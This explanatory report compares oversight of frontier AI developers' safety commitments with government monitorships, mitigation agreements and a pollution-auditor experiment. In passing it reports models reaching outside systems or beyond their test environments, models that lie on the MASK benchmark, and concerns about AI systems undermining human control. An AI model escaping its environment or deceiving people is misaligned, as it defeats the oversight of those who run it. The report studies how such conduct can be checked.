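# Verifying AI company commitments: lessons from monitored mitigation agreements, corporate monitorships and consent decrees

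## What a monitored agreement is, and what AI companies have promised

In a monitored agreement, a company accepts limits on its conduct and an outsider checks whether it keeps to them. Governments use these agreements when they would rather let a company carry on than block its deal or prosecute it, but cannot tell from outside whether it is doing what it said. A telecoms firm with a foreign owner may promise that nobody abroad can open its customers' call records. A bank may promise to stop using faulty paperwork to foreclose on homes. In both cases, only the company has the logs, files and staff routines that would show whether it kept its promise.

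Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, have made promises that pose the same difficulty. They have said they will test models for dangerous abilities before release, guard the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), and hold a model back if they cannot make it safe enough. Customers see the finished product, but not which tests the developer ran, how the model did, or whether a manager overrode the result.

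Most companies monitored under the older agreements had broken the law or needed a government's approval for something they wanted to do. Most AI developers were under neither pressure when they made their promises, and this difference matters more than any detail of drafting. A company that needs to close a merger or avoid a trial will let an outsider read its files, but it is much less obvious why a company would do so when it can decline.

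### Three families of agreement

| | What triggers it | Who signs | Who watches | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigation agreement | A transaction or activity that a government considers risky, usually a foreign investment | The parties to the deal and the agencies reviewing it | The agencies, the company's own security officer, often an outside monitor or auditor | Fines, a reopened review, in the worst case the deal itself |
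| Corporate monitorship | An investigation into misconduct | The company and the prosecutors or regulators | A monitor whom the company pays | A longer monitorship, or the prosecution that the company had avoided |
| Consent decree or consent order | A lawsuit or an agency's complaint | The company and the government body that brought the case; a court or agency then makes the settlement binding | The court or agency, often through a monitor or assessor | Punishment for breaching the order itself, such as contempt of court or civil penalties |

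The best-known mitigation agreements in the United States come from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body that reviews foreign investments. It can negotiate or impose conditions, usually in a contract called a national security agreement. The committee may do so only after it decides that other laws do not deal adequately with the risk and that the proposed measures will resolve it. It must also find that the measures are reasonably calculated to be effective, to allow the government to verify compliance, and to permit monitoring and enforcement, so it should reject a promise that nobody can check, even if the company is sincere.

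Once an agreement is in force, the Treasury Department coordinates the monitoring and names at least one other agency with a stake in the deal to share the work. The agencies inspect sites, read regular reports and investigate suspected breaches. They also rely on people inside the company. CFIUS often requires a security officer, and sometimes a security director or an observer on the board. If it wants the foreign investor to have no say at all, a proxy holder or voting trustee exercises the investor's role in governance. Although the company pays these people, the committee expects them to be available to meet the agencies without other company representatives present, and to act as they reasonably believe US national security requires.

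Corporate monitorships grew out of criminal law. A 2018 guide from NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general, traces the first recognized monitorship in a Justice Department criminal settlement to 1995, when the utility Consolidated Edison was facing sentencing for failing to disclose information after a steam-pipe explosion. Monitorships became more common after the energy company Enron collapsed at the turn of the century. The company avoids years of litigation or a conviction that could destroy it, and the government gets changes across the whole business, supervised by a monitor whom the company pays.

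A consent decree differs mainly in its legal force. The parties settle, and a court or agency then turns the settlement into an order. If the company later breaches the order, the government only has to prove the breach, not the original wrongdoing. The three types of arrangement overlap considerably in practice, since both consent decrees and mitigation agreements can appoint a monitor. The labels are most useful for showing whether a company that breaks its terms risks losing a deal, facing a revived prosecution or being punished by a court.

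### Monitor, auditor, assessor

People use "monitor", "auditor" and "assessor" loosely, but the differences affect what an outside reviewer is likely to notice. A monitor follows a company's compliance continuously and reports to a court or agency. An auditor judges compliance over a fixed past period. An assessor reports periodically on a company's privacy or security program under an order of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency.

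Suppose a company has promised that only twelve named engineers may open a certain database. A monitor might read the access logs every week and ask about a thirteenth name the same afternoon. An auditor might sample last year's logs in January and report whether access was in order. An assessor would judge whether the company's safeguards as a whole, including those on the database, met the order's requirements. All three could do honest work and still reach different conclusions about a breach in March that the company repaired in April, because they check at different times and judge different things.

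According to NAAG, monitors generally create and supervise the compliance programs meant to prevent a repeat of the misconduct, and often carry out audits. The Justice Department's 2008 guidance, the Morford Memo, excludes investigating past misconduct from the monitor's mandate. The monitor is independent of both the company and the government, and a monitor who is a lawyer represents neither.

### The chain that every arrangement needs

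A monitored agreement has seven linked parts. The National Mortgage Settlement of 2012 is a convenient example because it had all of them. After an investigation into abuses in mortgage servicing and foreclosure, 49 states and the federal government reached a $25 billion settlement with the five largest US banks. NAAG describes the settlement's parts in some detail.

1. A checkable promise. The banks accepted more than 300 servicing standards. A general promise to treat borrowers fairly would have given a checker very little to test.
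2. An independent checker. The governments appointed Joseph A. Smith Jr., North Carolina's commissioner of banks, as monitor. The banks paid his expenses, but a monitor owes no duties to the company that pays.
3. Access. The settlement set out Smith's access to information. Monitors in general can see the documents and question the employees that they reasonably need for the job.
4. Evidence. Somebody has to turn access into findings, and Smith could hire and supervise a large professional staff to do it. In other settlements the parties have weighed the costs and benefits of mystery shoppers and of software that searches marketing audio.
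5. A report that reaches someone with power. Smith filed regular public reports with the court. The banks could comment before he issued them.
6. A penalty. The settlement had terms on violations, on the banks' right to cure them, and on enforcement.
7. An end date. Smith's term ran for three and a half years.

The fourth part varies most in quality. A weak form is an attestation, a formal statement by the company that something is true, which the outsider relies on instead of checking. Software needs something stronger, because an inspector could read harmless source code while the company runs a different program. The inspector therefore needs build equivalence, which is proof that the running software was built from the inspected source code.

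Some agreements carry a suspended sanction, a penalty that the government has already imposed but holds back unless the company breaches its promises. The government then doesn't have to start a new case when it most needs leverage. An agreement can also penalize a company by extending its oversight. In a settlement with Education Management Corp., a for-profit school company, the state attorneys general could extend the outside administrator's term by up to two years if the company failed to reach and keep substantial compliance.

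A gap anywhere in the chain can make the rest nearly useless. A thorough investigation achieves little if only the manager whose department failed reads the findings, and even a powerful court cannot act on a breach that no one reports to it. How well complete chains work is a separate question. NAAG concluded that monitors had led to national settlements being implemented successfully and had lowered the states' enforcement costs. But its members chose those monitors, and the guide does not compare the monitored companies with similar ones that had no monitor.

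### What AI developers have promised

The first large set of promises dates from July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models before release to find dangers, known as red-teaming. They also promised to share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, help users recognize AI-generated content, and publish what their models can and cannot do. Researchers later scored the companies on these promises and found that the scores varied widely.

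In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced a more detailed set of commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen organizations agreed to them, including all seven companies from the 2023 list, the French developer Mistral AI, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, and China's Zhipu.ai. The text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), restates much of the 2023 list and adds eight numbered undertakings. Under the central one, each developer was to set a threshold at which a severe risk from a model would be intolerable unless reduced, check how close its models were to that threshold, and say in advance what it would do if they reached it. The signatories also undertook not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below the threshold.

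The developers were to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, showing how they had done this. A safety framework is a developer's own policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A few companies already had frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both published in 2023. Each developer writes its own framework, so it chooses the thresholds and can change them. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to change their approach, provided they explained the change in public.

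The Seoul text is a stronger promise than its reputation as a voluntary pledge might suggest. It ends by requiring that it be possible to assess whether a developer has crossed a threshold, which is close to the verifiability test that CFIUS must apply. It is much weaker on who should do the assessing. Developers should consider results from outside evaluators "as appropriate", a phrase that occurs four times in the commitments. The last undertaking is to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it, so a developer could keep this promise by saying that it involves none of them. Developers may also withhold information from the public if disclosing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society.

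Outside checking became a commitment in its own right when President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The document is also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" in the accord's name means AI in general. Trump signed an order the same day replacing the older term in federal usage.

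The signatories committed to four layers of controls and audits. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reproduces much of the wording. The first layer is a set of internal controls that track what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from breaking into technical systems. In the second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. In the third, the company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". In the fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

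That third layer is the accord's only requirement for outside evaluation, and its wording leaves the companies a lot of room. Because "as intended" means as the company intended, a developer with undemanding controls that run as designed could get a clean report. The word "or" also lets a company hire only an auditor, who examines procedures, or only an evaluator, who tests a model's behavior. The four layers set no frequency for the assessments and give the outsider no stated right to see anything in particular. They also name no reader outside the company, although the signatories say the layers will give customers and the public confidence.

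Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, has criticized the accord for not defining who qualifies as an outside assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigor. One might, for example, hire the firm that helped design its controls. Schellman sells this kind of assessment and would benefit from stricter rules about who may perform it, but anyone can confirm that the definitions are missing by reading the third layer. Some developers have gone beyond the accord by hosting embedded evaluators, independent assessors whose access to internal systems, staff and documents resembles an employee's.

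The accord carries no legal penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The companies did sign under some pressure. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached outside systems or beyond their test environments. The signatories also accepted that it may one day make sense to turn the four layers into law, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). California and the European Union have already written some safety duties for developers into statute. But embarrassment and the prospect of legislation constrain a company less than a pending indictment does. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's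 chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the accord was only "a start".

Commentators disagree about whether this kind of self-regulation can work. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the accord in many ways a positive step toward an industry standard, though questions remain. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that it will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Much depends on what happens after a bad finding. Desai imagines an evaluator who discovers a serious cybersecurity weakness in a model, and a developer that disputes the finding or presses for a narrower scope. Under the accord, the evaluator would take the dispute to a committee of the developer's own board, whereas a monitor working under a national security agreement would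 take it to federal agencies with the power to enforce the contract.

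## Writing promises that an outsider can check

Whether a mitigation measure meets CFIUS's legal test of being effective, verifiable and enforceable depends largely on its wording. In *Department of Justice Announces Increased Monitoring and Enforcement of National Security Agreements*, the law firm Wiley explains that the committee asks how an obligation would work in the "real world" and whether the obligation accounts for the motives for the deal and the parties' incentives. If a foreign buyer wants a company mainly for its engineering data, the promise about that data has to be worded to hold up even when someone is looking for loopholes.

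CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025 describes that year's measures as "specific and verifiable actions". Some companies had to separate their computer networks, keep certain facilities in the United States, or notify the government and give it time to object before changing where they stored data. An inspector can test the network, visit the building and compare the servers' locations with the notices on file. The purposes behind such measures are much harder to test, and many AI commitments state only a purpose. A CFIUS chart from July 2026 lists purposes and measures in separate columns. One purpose is to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive personal data, while the sample measures include source code reviews, limits on who can reach a system, and outside audits.

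CFIUS has published penalty cases that show why the wording of a promise matters. One company had promised to keep a statement about its foreign ownership on its website. It failed to do so twice and paid $990,000 in 2023. Two others missed fixed deadlines for ending a foreign buyer's stake, and paid $200,000 and $100,000. Nobody needed to argue over what these promises meant, but someone still had to check whether they were kept, because the company with the missing website statement had not reported itself.

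The $60 million penalty against T-Mobile in 2024, the committee's largest, depended on less precise terms. CFIUS found that the company had failed to take "appropriate measures" against unauthorized access to sensitive data in 2020 and 2021, and to report some incidents "promptly". T-Mobile replied, in a statement quoted in Insurance Journal (2024), that the data never left the law enforcement community and that it had reported the problem "in a timely manner". Both descriptions could apply to the same delay. Neither side said publicly how long T-Mobile took to report or whether the agreement set a deadline.

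### What counts as access

Ankura's *Common Causes of CFIUS Agreement Non-Compliance and Enforcement Risk* lists undefined terms first. Ankura is a consulting firm that audits and monitors companies under these agreements, and also sells them advice. "Access" is a difficult term to define because a person can get protected data by logging in with approved credentials, exploiting weak security, receiving it from an authorized colleague, or walking up to a server or a printout. Suppose an engineer abroad has a working login to a protected database but has never used it. The company might count only people who opened the database, while the agency counts everyone who could have. They would then disagree about whether the company had breached the agreement, even if they had identical logs.

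Drafters often leave these terms broad on purpose, so that later changes at the company don't open a way around the agreement. A list of named databases, for example, would miss one that the company builds next year. Ankura therefore recommends that the company keep the broad term but write down how it will apply it, use the same definition in all its policies, and show it to the monitoring agencies. Agencies that don't object may still disagree later, but both sides will have had a chance to find differences in interpretation before they cause a breach. CFIUS also uses its opening meetings with companies to settle questions of interpretation.

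Definitions have to cover contractors too. Nokia's *U.S. National Security Agreement and U.S. Carrier Compliance Standards* (2026) defines the "Authorized Personnel" who may handle protected information or access US communications infrastructure. Nokia writes the relevant obligations into its suppliers' contracts and treats any breach of them as a material breach of the contract.

### Scoring the White House commitments

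The White House's 2023 AI commitments are three pages long, compared with 90 pages for TikTok's draft security agreement with CFIUS, according to Fortune (2024). To make these commitments measurable, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores 16 companies on them: the seven original signatories and nine that joined later. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 52%, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

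The commitment to protect model weights had the lowest average score, 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it. Its three indicators covered cybersecurity for the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. The scores measure published evidence, so a company with excellent but secret defenses would also get zero. Some signatories barely develop models, so the commitment fits them poorly. But for each indicator, at least one company published enough to meet it, so others could probably disclose more without making their weights easier to steal.

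The disagreements between the scorers are just as useful to anyone drafting a promise. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, or about 76%. They named ambiguous wording as a main cause of their disagreements. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organizations, but a careful scorer could also have denied it the point because end-to-end encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment state its specific goal and the evidence that would show completion, with finer detail in an appendix if necessary.

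### "Appropriate" safeguards

Safety frameworks are more technical than the 2023 commitments, but their most important sentences are often just as loose. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collects extracts from 12 companies' frameworks. If a model crosses one of Amazon's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards". Amazon decides what is appropriate, so an auditor who found a model whose only safeguard was a weak filter could not call it a breach. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with a "High" capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". xAI outlines thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", so using none of the procedures would not contradict that sentence. Regulators write loose phrases too, such as the "comprehensive privacy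 program" in Federal Trade Commission orders.

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a dispute over such wording at a product launch. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. Critics said this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that its framework was "ambiguous" and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. The AI commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler found the text unambiguous. Nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to settle the question before release.

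Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". That same month, its updated Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first answered that its evaluations of the earlier model still applied, and later added that it had run additional ones.

xAI did set a number. In August 2025 it ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, on the grounds that the limit did not apply to a model for coding. The threshold was perfectly clear, but xAI had not fixed in advance which models it covered.

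### When a company can rewrite its own promise

Better wording achieves little if the company can change it whenever it likes. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to require the company to pause development if a model reached a dangerous capability and the required safeguards were not ready. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, released in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

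Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a less obvious reason. A finding of danger could force a ruinous slowdown, so the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result. But this is a serious argument against attaching a severe consequence to a test that the company marks itself, and a good argument for having someone else mark it. Kaplan's reason is harder for an outside checker to address, because verification would not make Anthropic's competitors pause as well.

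Reviewers normally check whether a company is complying with the current version of its commitments. A reviewer who checked Anthropic in March 2026 could not have found a breach of the pause commitment, because it no longer existed. California law requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but Anthropic had written a separate, thinner document to satisfy that law.

A company under a mitigation agreement needs the government's consent to change its terms. At the end of 2025 CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions. Only four had changed materially during the year, and another 23 had ended. The process may be getting easier. MLex (2026) quotes an invitation to companies to request a waiver, an amendment or an end to their terms: "Don't be shy telling us." But companies must still ask first, and the government can refuse. A voluntary commitment can copy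 part of this arrangement by requiring public notice before any change and keeping the old wording in force until the notice period ends. Such a rule would not have stopped Anthropic, but it would have given customers, staff and legislators time to respond.

### Three ways to grade compliance

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sets out how an outsider could judge whether a developer follows its own framework. The paper treats this as a separate question from whether the framework is good enough to control the risks.

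| Method | What the reviewer does | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade the framework as written | Gives each commitment a pass or fail, or a degree of compliance | Cheap, and easy to compare with the published text | The reviewer has to interpret vague wording |
| Use a control framework | Tests a random selection of concrete controls that support each commitment | Shows what the company needs to fix | Costs more, and rigid controls may not suit new risks |
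| Use a process maturity framework | Rates how well developed each process is against a target level | Encourages continuous improvement | Costly, and can favor process over simple one-time fixes |

The objective in the sample control framework is to keep a model's safety case accurate after release. A safety case is the documented argument that the model is safe enough. The controls include having two named staff members monitor the safety case, reviewing threats every quarter, and holding a meeting after each release. The reviewer marks each control as in place or not. The sample maturity framework rates how well a company forecasts when its models will reach dangerous capabilities. At the lowest of five levels, the company makes few or no forecasts. At the middle level, which is often the target, it has a fully described process, follows it consistently and uses the results in management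 decisions.

Homewood and colleagues suggest grading a company against its framework as written for a minimal review, a light set of controls for a more ambitious one, and a detailed set for a comprehensive one. They think maturity ratings probably go beyond what a compliance review needs. Controls look like the best fit for AI commitments, because two reviewers are likely to agree on whether, for example, a quarterly meeting took place. However, the company or a firm it hires would normally write the controls, and could turn a demanding commitment into an easy checklist. The reviewer should therefore also judge whether the controls fairly reflect the commitment.

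### Rewriting one sentence

Amazon's promise of "appropriate safeguards" would need much more detail before an outsider could check it. For cyberattacks, one of the risks Amazon's framework covers, a checkable version with illustrative numbers could read as follows.

1. Scope: This promise covers every frontier model that Amazon trains, including updated versions, models for special purposes such as coding, and models that only Amazon's staff use.
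2. Threshold: A model crosses the cyber threshold if it breaks into at least three of ten test networks without human help. The outside reviewer approves the networks.
3. Safeguards: Nobody outside the testing team may use a model that crosses the threshold until its safeguards stop at least 98% of 1,000 attempts at misuse. The reviewer keeps these attempts secret from the developers.
4. Evidence: Amazon keeps the test settings, full results and signed release decision for three years, and gives the reviewer copies within five working days.
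5. Frequency: Amazon runs the tests before anyone uses the model, after every update to it, and at least every three months.
6. Notice: Amazon informs the reviewer within 72 hours if a model in use crosses the threshold or its safeguards fall below 98%. It publishes any change to this promise, next to the old wording, 30 days before the change takes effect.

With this scope, Amazon could not do what xAI did and exempt a coding model after seeing its score. It also could not rely on its evaluations of an earlier model, as Google at first did, because the duty to test applies to every update. If the safeguards stopped only 960 of the 1,000 attempts, the reviewer could report a breach without first deciding what "appropriate" means.

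Amazon would give up a good deal of discretion in return. It would have to hold back a model whose safeguards stopped 979 of 1,000 attempts, even if its engineers thought the remaining failures were harmless. Passing the test would not prove that the model was safe, since attackers can make far more than 1,000 attempts. A reviewer who checks only compliance would not judge whether the promised 98% is strict enough.

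### Box-ticking and stale rules

Many people who work on AI policy distrust rules this precise, because a company that knows exactly what it has to pass may aim for the pass mark and stop looking for dangers that the test leaves out. After the dispute over its coding model, xAI released another model with a MASK result of 49%, which Gallagher places just below the company's limit. That does not show that xAI trained the model to meet the limit, but a fixed limit gives companies an incentive to do so.

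Precise rules also become outdated quickly. If scores on a reasoning test rise from 31.1% to 84.6% between two versions of a product, the test will not separate strong models from weak ones for long. Homewood and colleagues warn that rigid controls could make a company slower to respond to new risks. Gallagher reports the policy analyst Dean Ball's argument that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that California's law is arguably stronger for not prescribing them. Government agreements can become outdated too. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that CFIUS had no documented committee-wide process for reviewing whether its agreements were still relevant.

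Vague rules don't prevent box-ticking, though. Homewood and colleagues expect it when a commitment is so vague that a wide range of behavior would satisfy it. The worry that detailed rules will become outdated is stronger, but it mainly affects where to put the detail. A developer can keep the purpose and the duty to test in the main commitment, and put the test networks and pass marks in an appendix with a fixed review date. Keeping the test cases secret makes it harder to train a model specifically to pass them.

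Somebody still has to update the appendix, and a developer doing so alone could lower the pass mark whenever a launch was at stake. Gallagher points to financial auditing, where a nonprofit with technical expertise, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the accounting rules instead of the companies being audited. A federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a version for AI in which the government sets the outcomes it wants and licensed private bodies compete to develop the methods. No such institution existed when Gallagher wrote in 2026, and it would have to replace outdated tests within months to be of much use.

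## Who chooses and pays the monitor

In most monitored agreements, the company helps choose its own monitor and pays the fees. This saves the government money, but a monitor who wants more work has a reason to go easy on the company. This can happen without bribery. A company choosing among several honest firms can pick the one that asks the fewest questions, and the other firms will notice that asking fewer questions wins business.

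Choosing a monitor and paying for one are separate powers. A company that chooses its own monitor can pick a lenient one even if taxpayers pay, but it cannot do so if a government chooses the monitor and bills the company.

### How US agencies select monitors

When a CFIUS agreement requires an outside monitor, the company usually nominates a candidate, often a consulting firm, and the agencies that oversee the agreement approve or reject it. The company then signs a contract with the monitor and pays it, although the monitor answers to the agencies. In 2018, Congress addressed this conflict of interest by requiring CFIUS to ensure that the monitor owes the company no fiduciary duty, meaning no legal duty to put the company's interests first.

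That duty is harder to separate from the client relationship in practice than in law. Cook, Levesque and Shahid (2021), in *Third Party Monitors in CFIUS National Security Mitigation Agreements*, describe the monitor as the agencies' representative inside the company, continually asking what the agencies would expect to see. But they also describe the monitor coaching managers, supplying template policies, and sometimes arguing the company's side when it wants to change how it complies. A monitor that helped design a control could later be testing its own advice.

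All three worked for Ankura, which sells monitoring, so a collaborative role suits them commercially. The role still has some merit. Cook, Banerji and Klemencic, also of Ankura, argue in *Successful CFIUS Monitorships* that a monitor needs the trust of both the government and the business, and staff probably do report problems sooner to someone they trust.

The agencies can veto unsuitable candidates, but they can only consider firms the company puts forward. The Commerce Department avoided this limit with the Chinese telecoms company ZTE by selecting the compliance coordinator itself.

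Government selection also has problems. In 2007 Chris Christie, then the US attorney for New Jersey, settled a kickback investigation into makers of artificial hips and knees. He picked John Ashcroft, the former attorney general he had served under, to monitor one of the companies, Zimmer. Zimmer expected to pay Ashcroft's firm between $28 million and $52 million. Members of Congress complained of cronyism, and in March 2008 the Justice Department issued the Morford Memo, which stopped US attorneys from choosing monitors on their own. The memo required that monitors be chosen on merit and have no actual or potential conflicts of interest, but it didn't prescribe a single procedure.

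Later memos set out how monitors are chosen. Under the Breuer Memo, which covers criminal cases, the company proposes at least three candidates, and a department committee picks one or asks for a new list. The Delery Memo of 2016 covers civil cases and sometimes lets the government propose the list. A company can fill its list with lenient candidates, so the committee's right to reject all of them is an important safeguard.

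NAAG describes other rules on who is eligible. Under the department's memos and the American Bar Association's 2015 standards, a monitor should not take a position with the company for at least a year after the monitorship ends. The bar association also excludes government staff who worked on the original case and people who ran a compliance program that failed to prevent the wrongdoing. Someone who has worked for the company before may still be eligible, depending on how significant and how recent the work was. The association recommends advertising the monitor's position when possible, which would bring in candidates neither side already knows.

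State attorneys general have mostly chosen the monitor themselves and named that person in the settlement. They proposed Joseph Smith for the mortgage banks and Thomas Perrelli, a former associate US attorney general, for Education Management Corp. Up to 2018, all the monitors they used had been state regulators or law enforcement officials. They were unlikely to go easy on a company to win its business, but a government that keeps choosing from its own circle is likely to face the same complaint as Christie.

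Complaints about the cost of monitors led to the latest change in May 2025, when Matthew Galeotti, who headed the Justice Department's Criminal Division, told prosecutors to weigh that cost against the seriousness of the misconduct and the company's size. His memo called for a cap on hourly rates, an approved budget, and at least two meetings a year among the company, monitor and government, but companies still propose the candidates.

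These controls deal with a different conflict of interest. A monitor who charges by the hour earns more by finding more to check, even when the extra work adds little. But if the cap is too low, the monitor may not be able to afford proper checks, as the case of India's pollution auditors shows.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. The scheme did have safeguards that looked strict on paper: auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

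Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants eligible for this kind of audit in the industrial regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new rules and left 240 under the old ones.

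| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid whatever price it agreed with the auditor | A central pool paid a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to cover the measurements |
| Re-checks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, without warning |
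| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay depended on how closely readings matched the re-checks |

To score accuracy, the researchers calculated this for each pollutant:

difference = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ standard deviation of the repeat readings

Dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely readings vary, puts all the pollutants on one scale. The researchers averaged the differences separately for water and air pollutants, and then averaged the two results. A score of 0 meant that the auditor's readings matched the re-checks, and −1 meant that they were one standard deviation too low. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the more accurate half 52,500, which kept average pay at 45,000.

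Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants still audited under the old rules. The auditors of these plants did not know this could happen, and the re-checks did not affect their pay. In 29% of cases, the auditor had falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which was low enough to avoid the regulator's attention but less suspicious than a perfect result. The new rules cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

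Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, including 15 in the second year. The same firms reported more truthfully when the plant had not chosen or paid them and when someone might repeat their measurements. Better vetting to remove a few dishonest auditors would therefore not have been enough to fix the original problem.

The researchers also surveyed pollution at both groups of plants about six months after the last audits. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, and the dirtiest of those plants had made the largest cuts. Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so the dirtiest plants risked the most if auditors reported accurately.

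### How far the result carries over

Because the reforms were introduced together, Duflo and colleagues could not separate their effects, although they found some nonexperimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own. They argue that the parts reinforced one another. Without re-checks, a plant could pay an auditor on the side. Without random assignment, an auditor known for leniency would still win future work. Without adequate pay, an independent auditor might not take the measurements. An AI developer that copied only the central pool and still chose its evaluators might therefore gain very little.

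Re-checking is the hardest part to copy for AI. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later. Another team could likewise rerun a hacking test on the same version of a model, with the same tools and time limit, and compare the scores. It could also check whether a required meeting took place or who had access to the weights. But an overall judgment that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe is much harder to repeat. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Two careful evaluators could disagree about whether a system might do so without either being biased.

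Random assignment also requires enough qualified evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the study's first year, and each could do roughly the same job. Far fewer organizations can judge a frontier model, and they specialize in different risks. Finally, the plants cut pollution because the regulator could fine them, close them or cut off their electricity. Honest reports about an AI developer might change its behavior less if nobody has comparable powers over it.

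The experiment is still strong evidence against relying on professional pride and the threat of losing a license to keep auditors honest. Gujarat's auditors had technical qualifications and government certificates, yet they falsely reported compliance in more than a quarter of their readings.

### Who pays METR and Accenture

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) said that independent evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. It also announced that Anthropic had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. METR fits these criteria better than Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic had announced as an evaluator a month earlier.

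METR relies on donations from supporters including the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, as well as foundations and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release under an unpaid agreement, but Anthropic could review and edit the published summary (METR, 2026).

But AI companies do give METR free use of their models, sometimes for general research as well as evaluations. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, has written that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave this free use as an example. Another example was that METR was open to donations from AI companies' employees, though not senior decision-makers, and only if these donations made up less than half of its funding.

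Accenture has much larger commercial ties to Anthropic. Its AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture also sells help with deploying AI, so a damning report on Anthropic's models could hurt Accenture's own sales.

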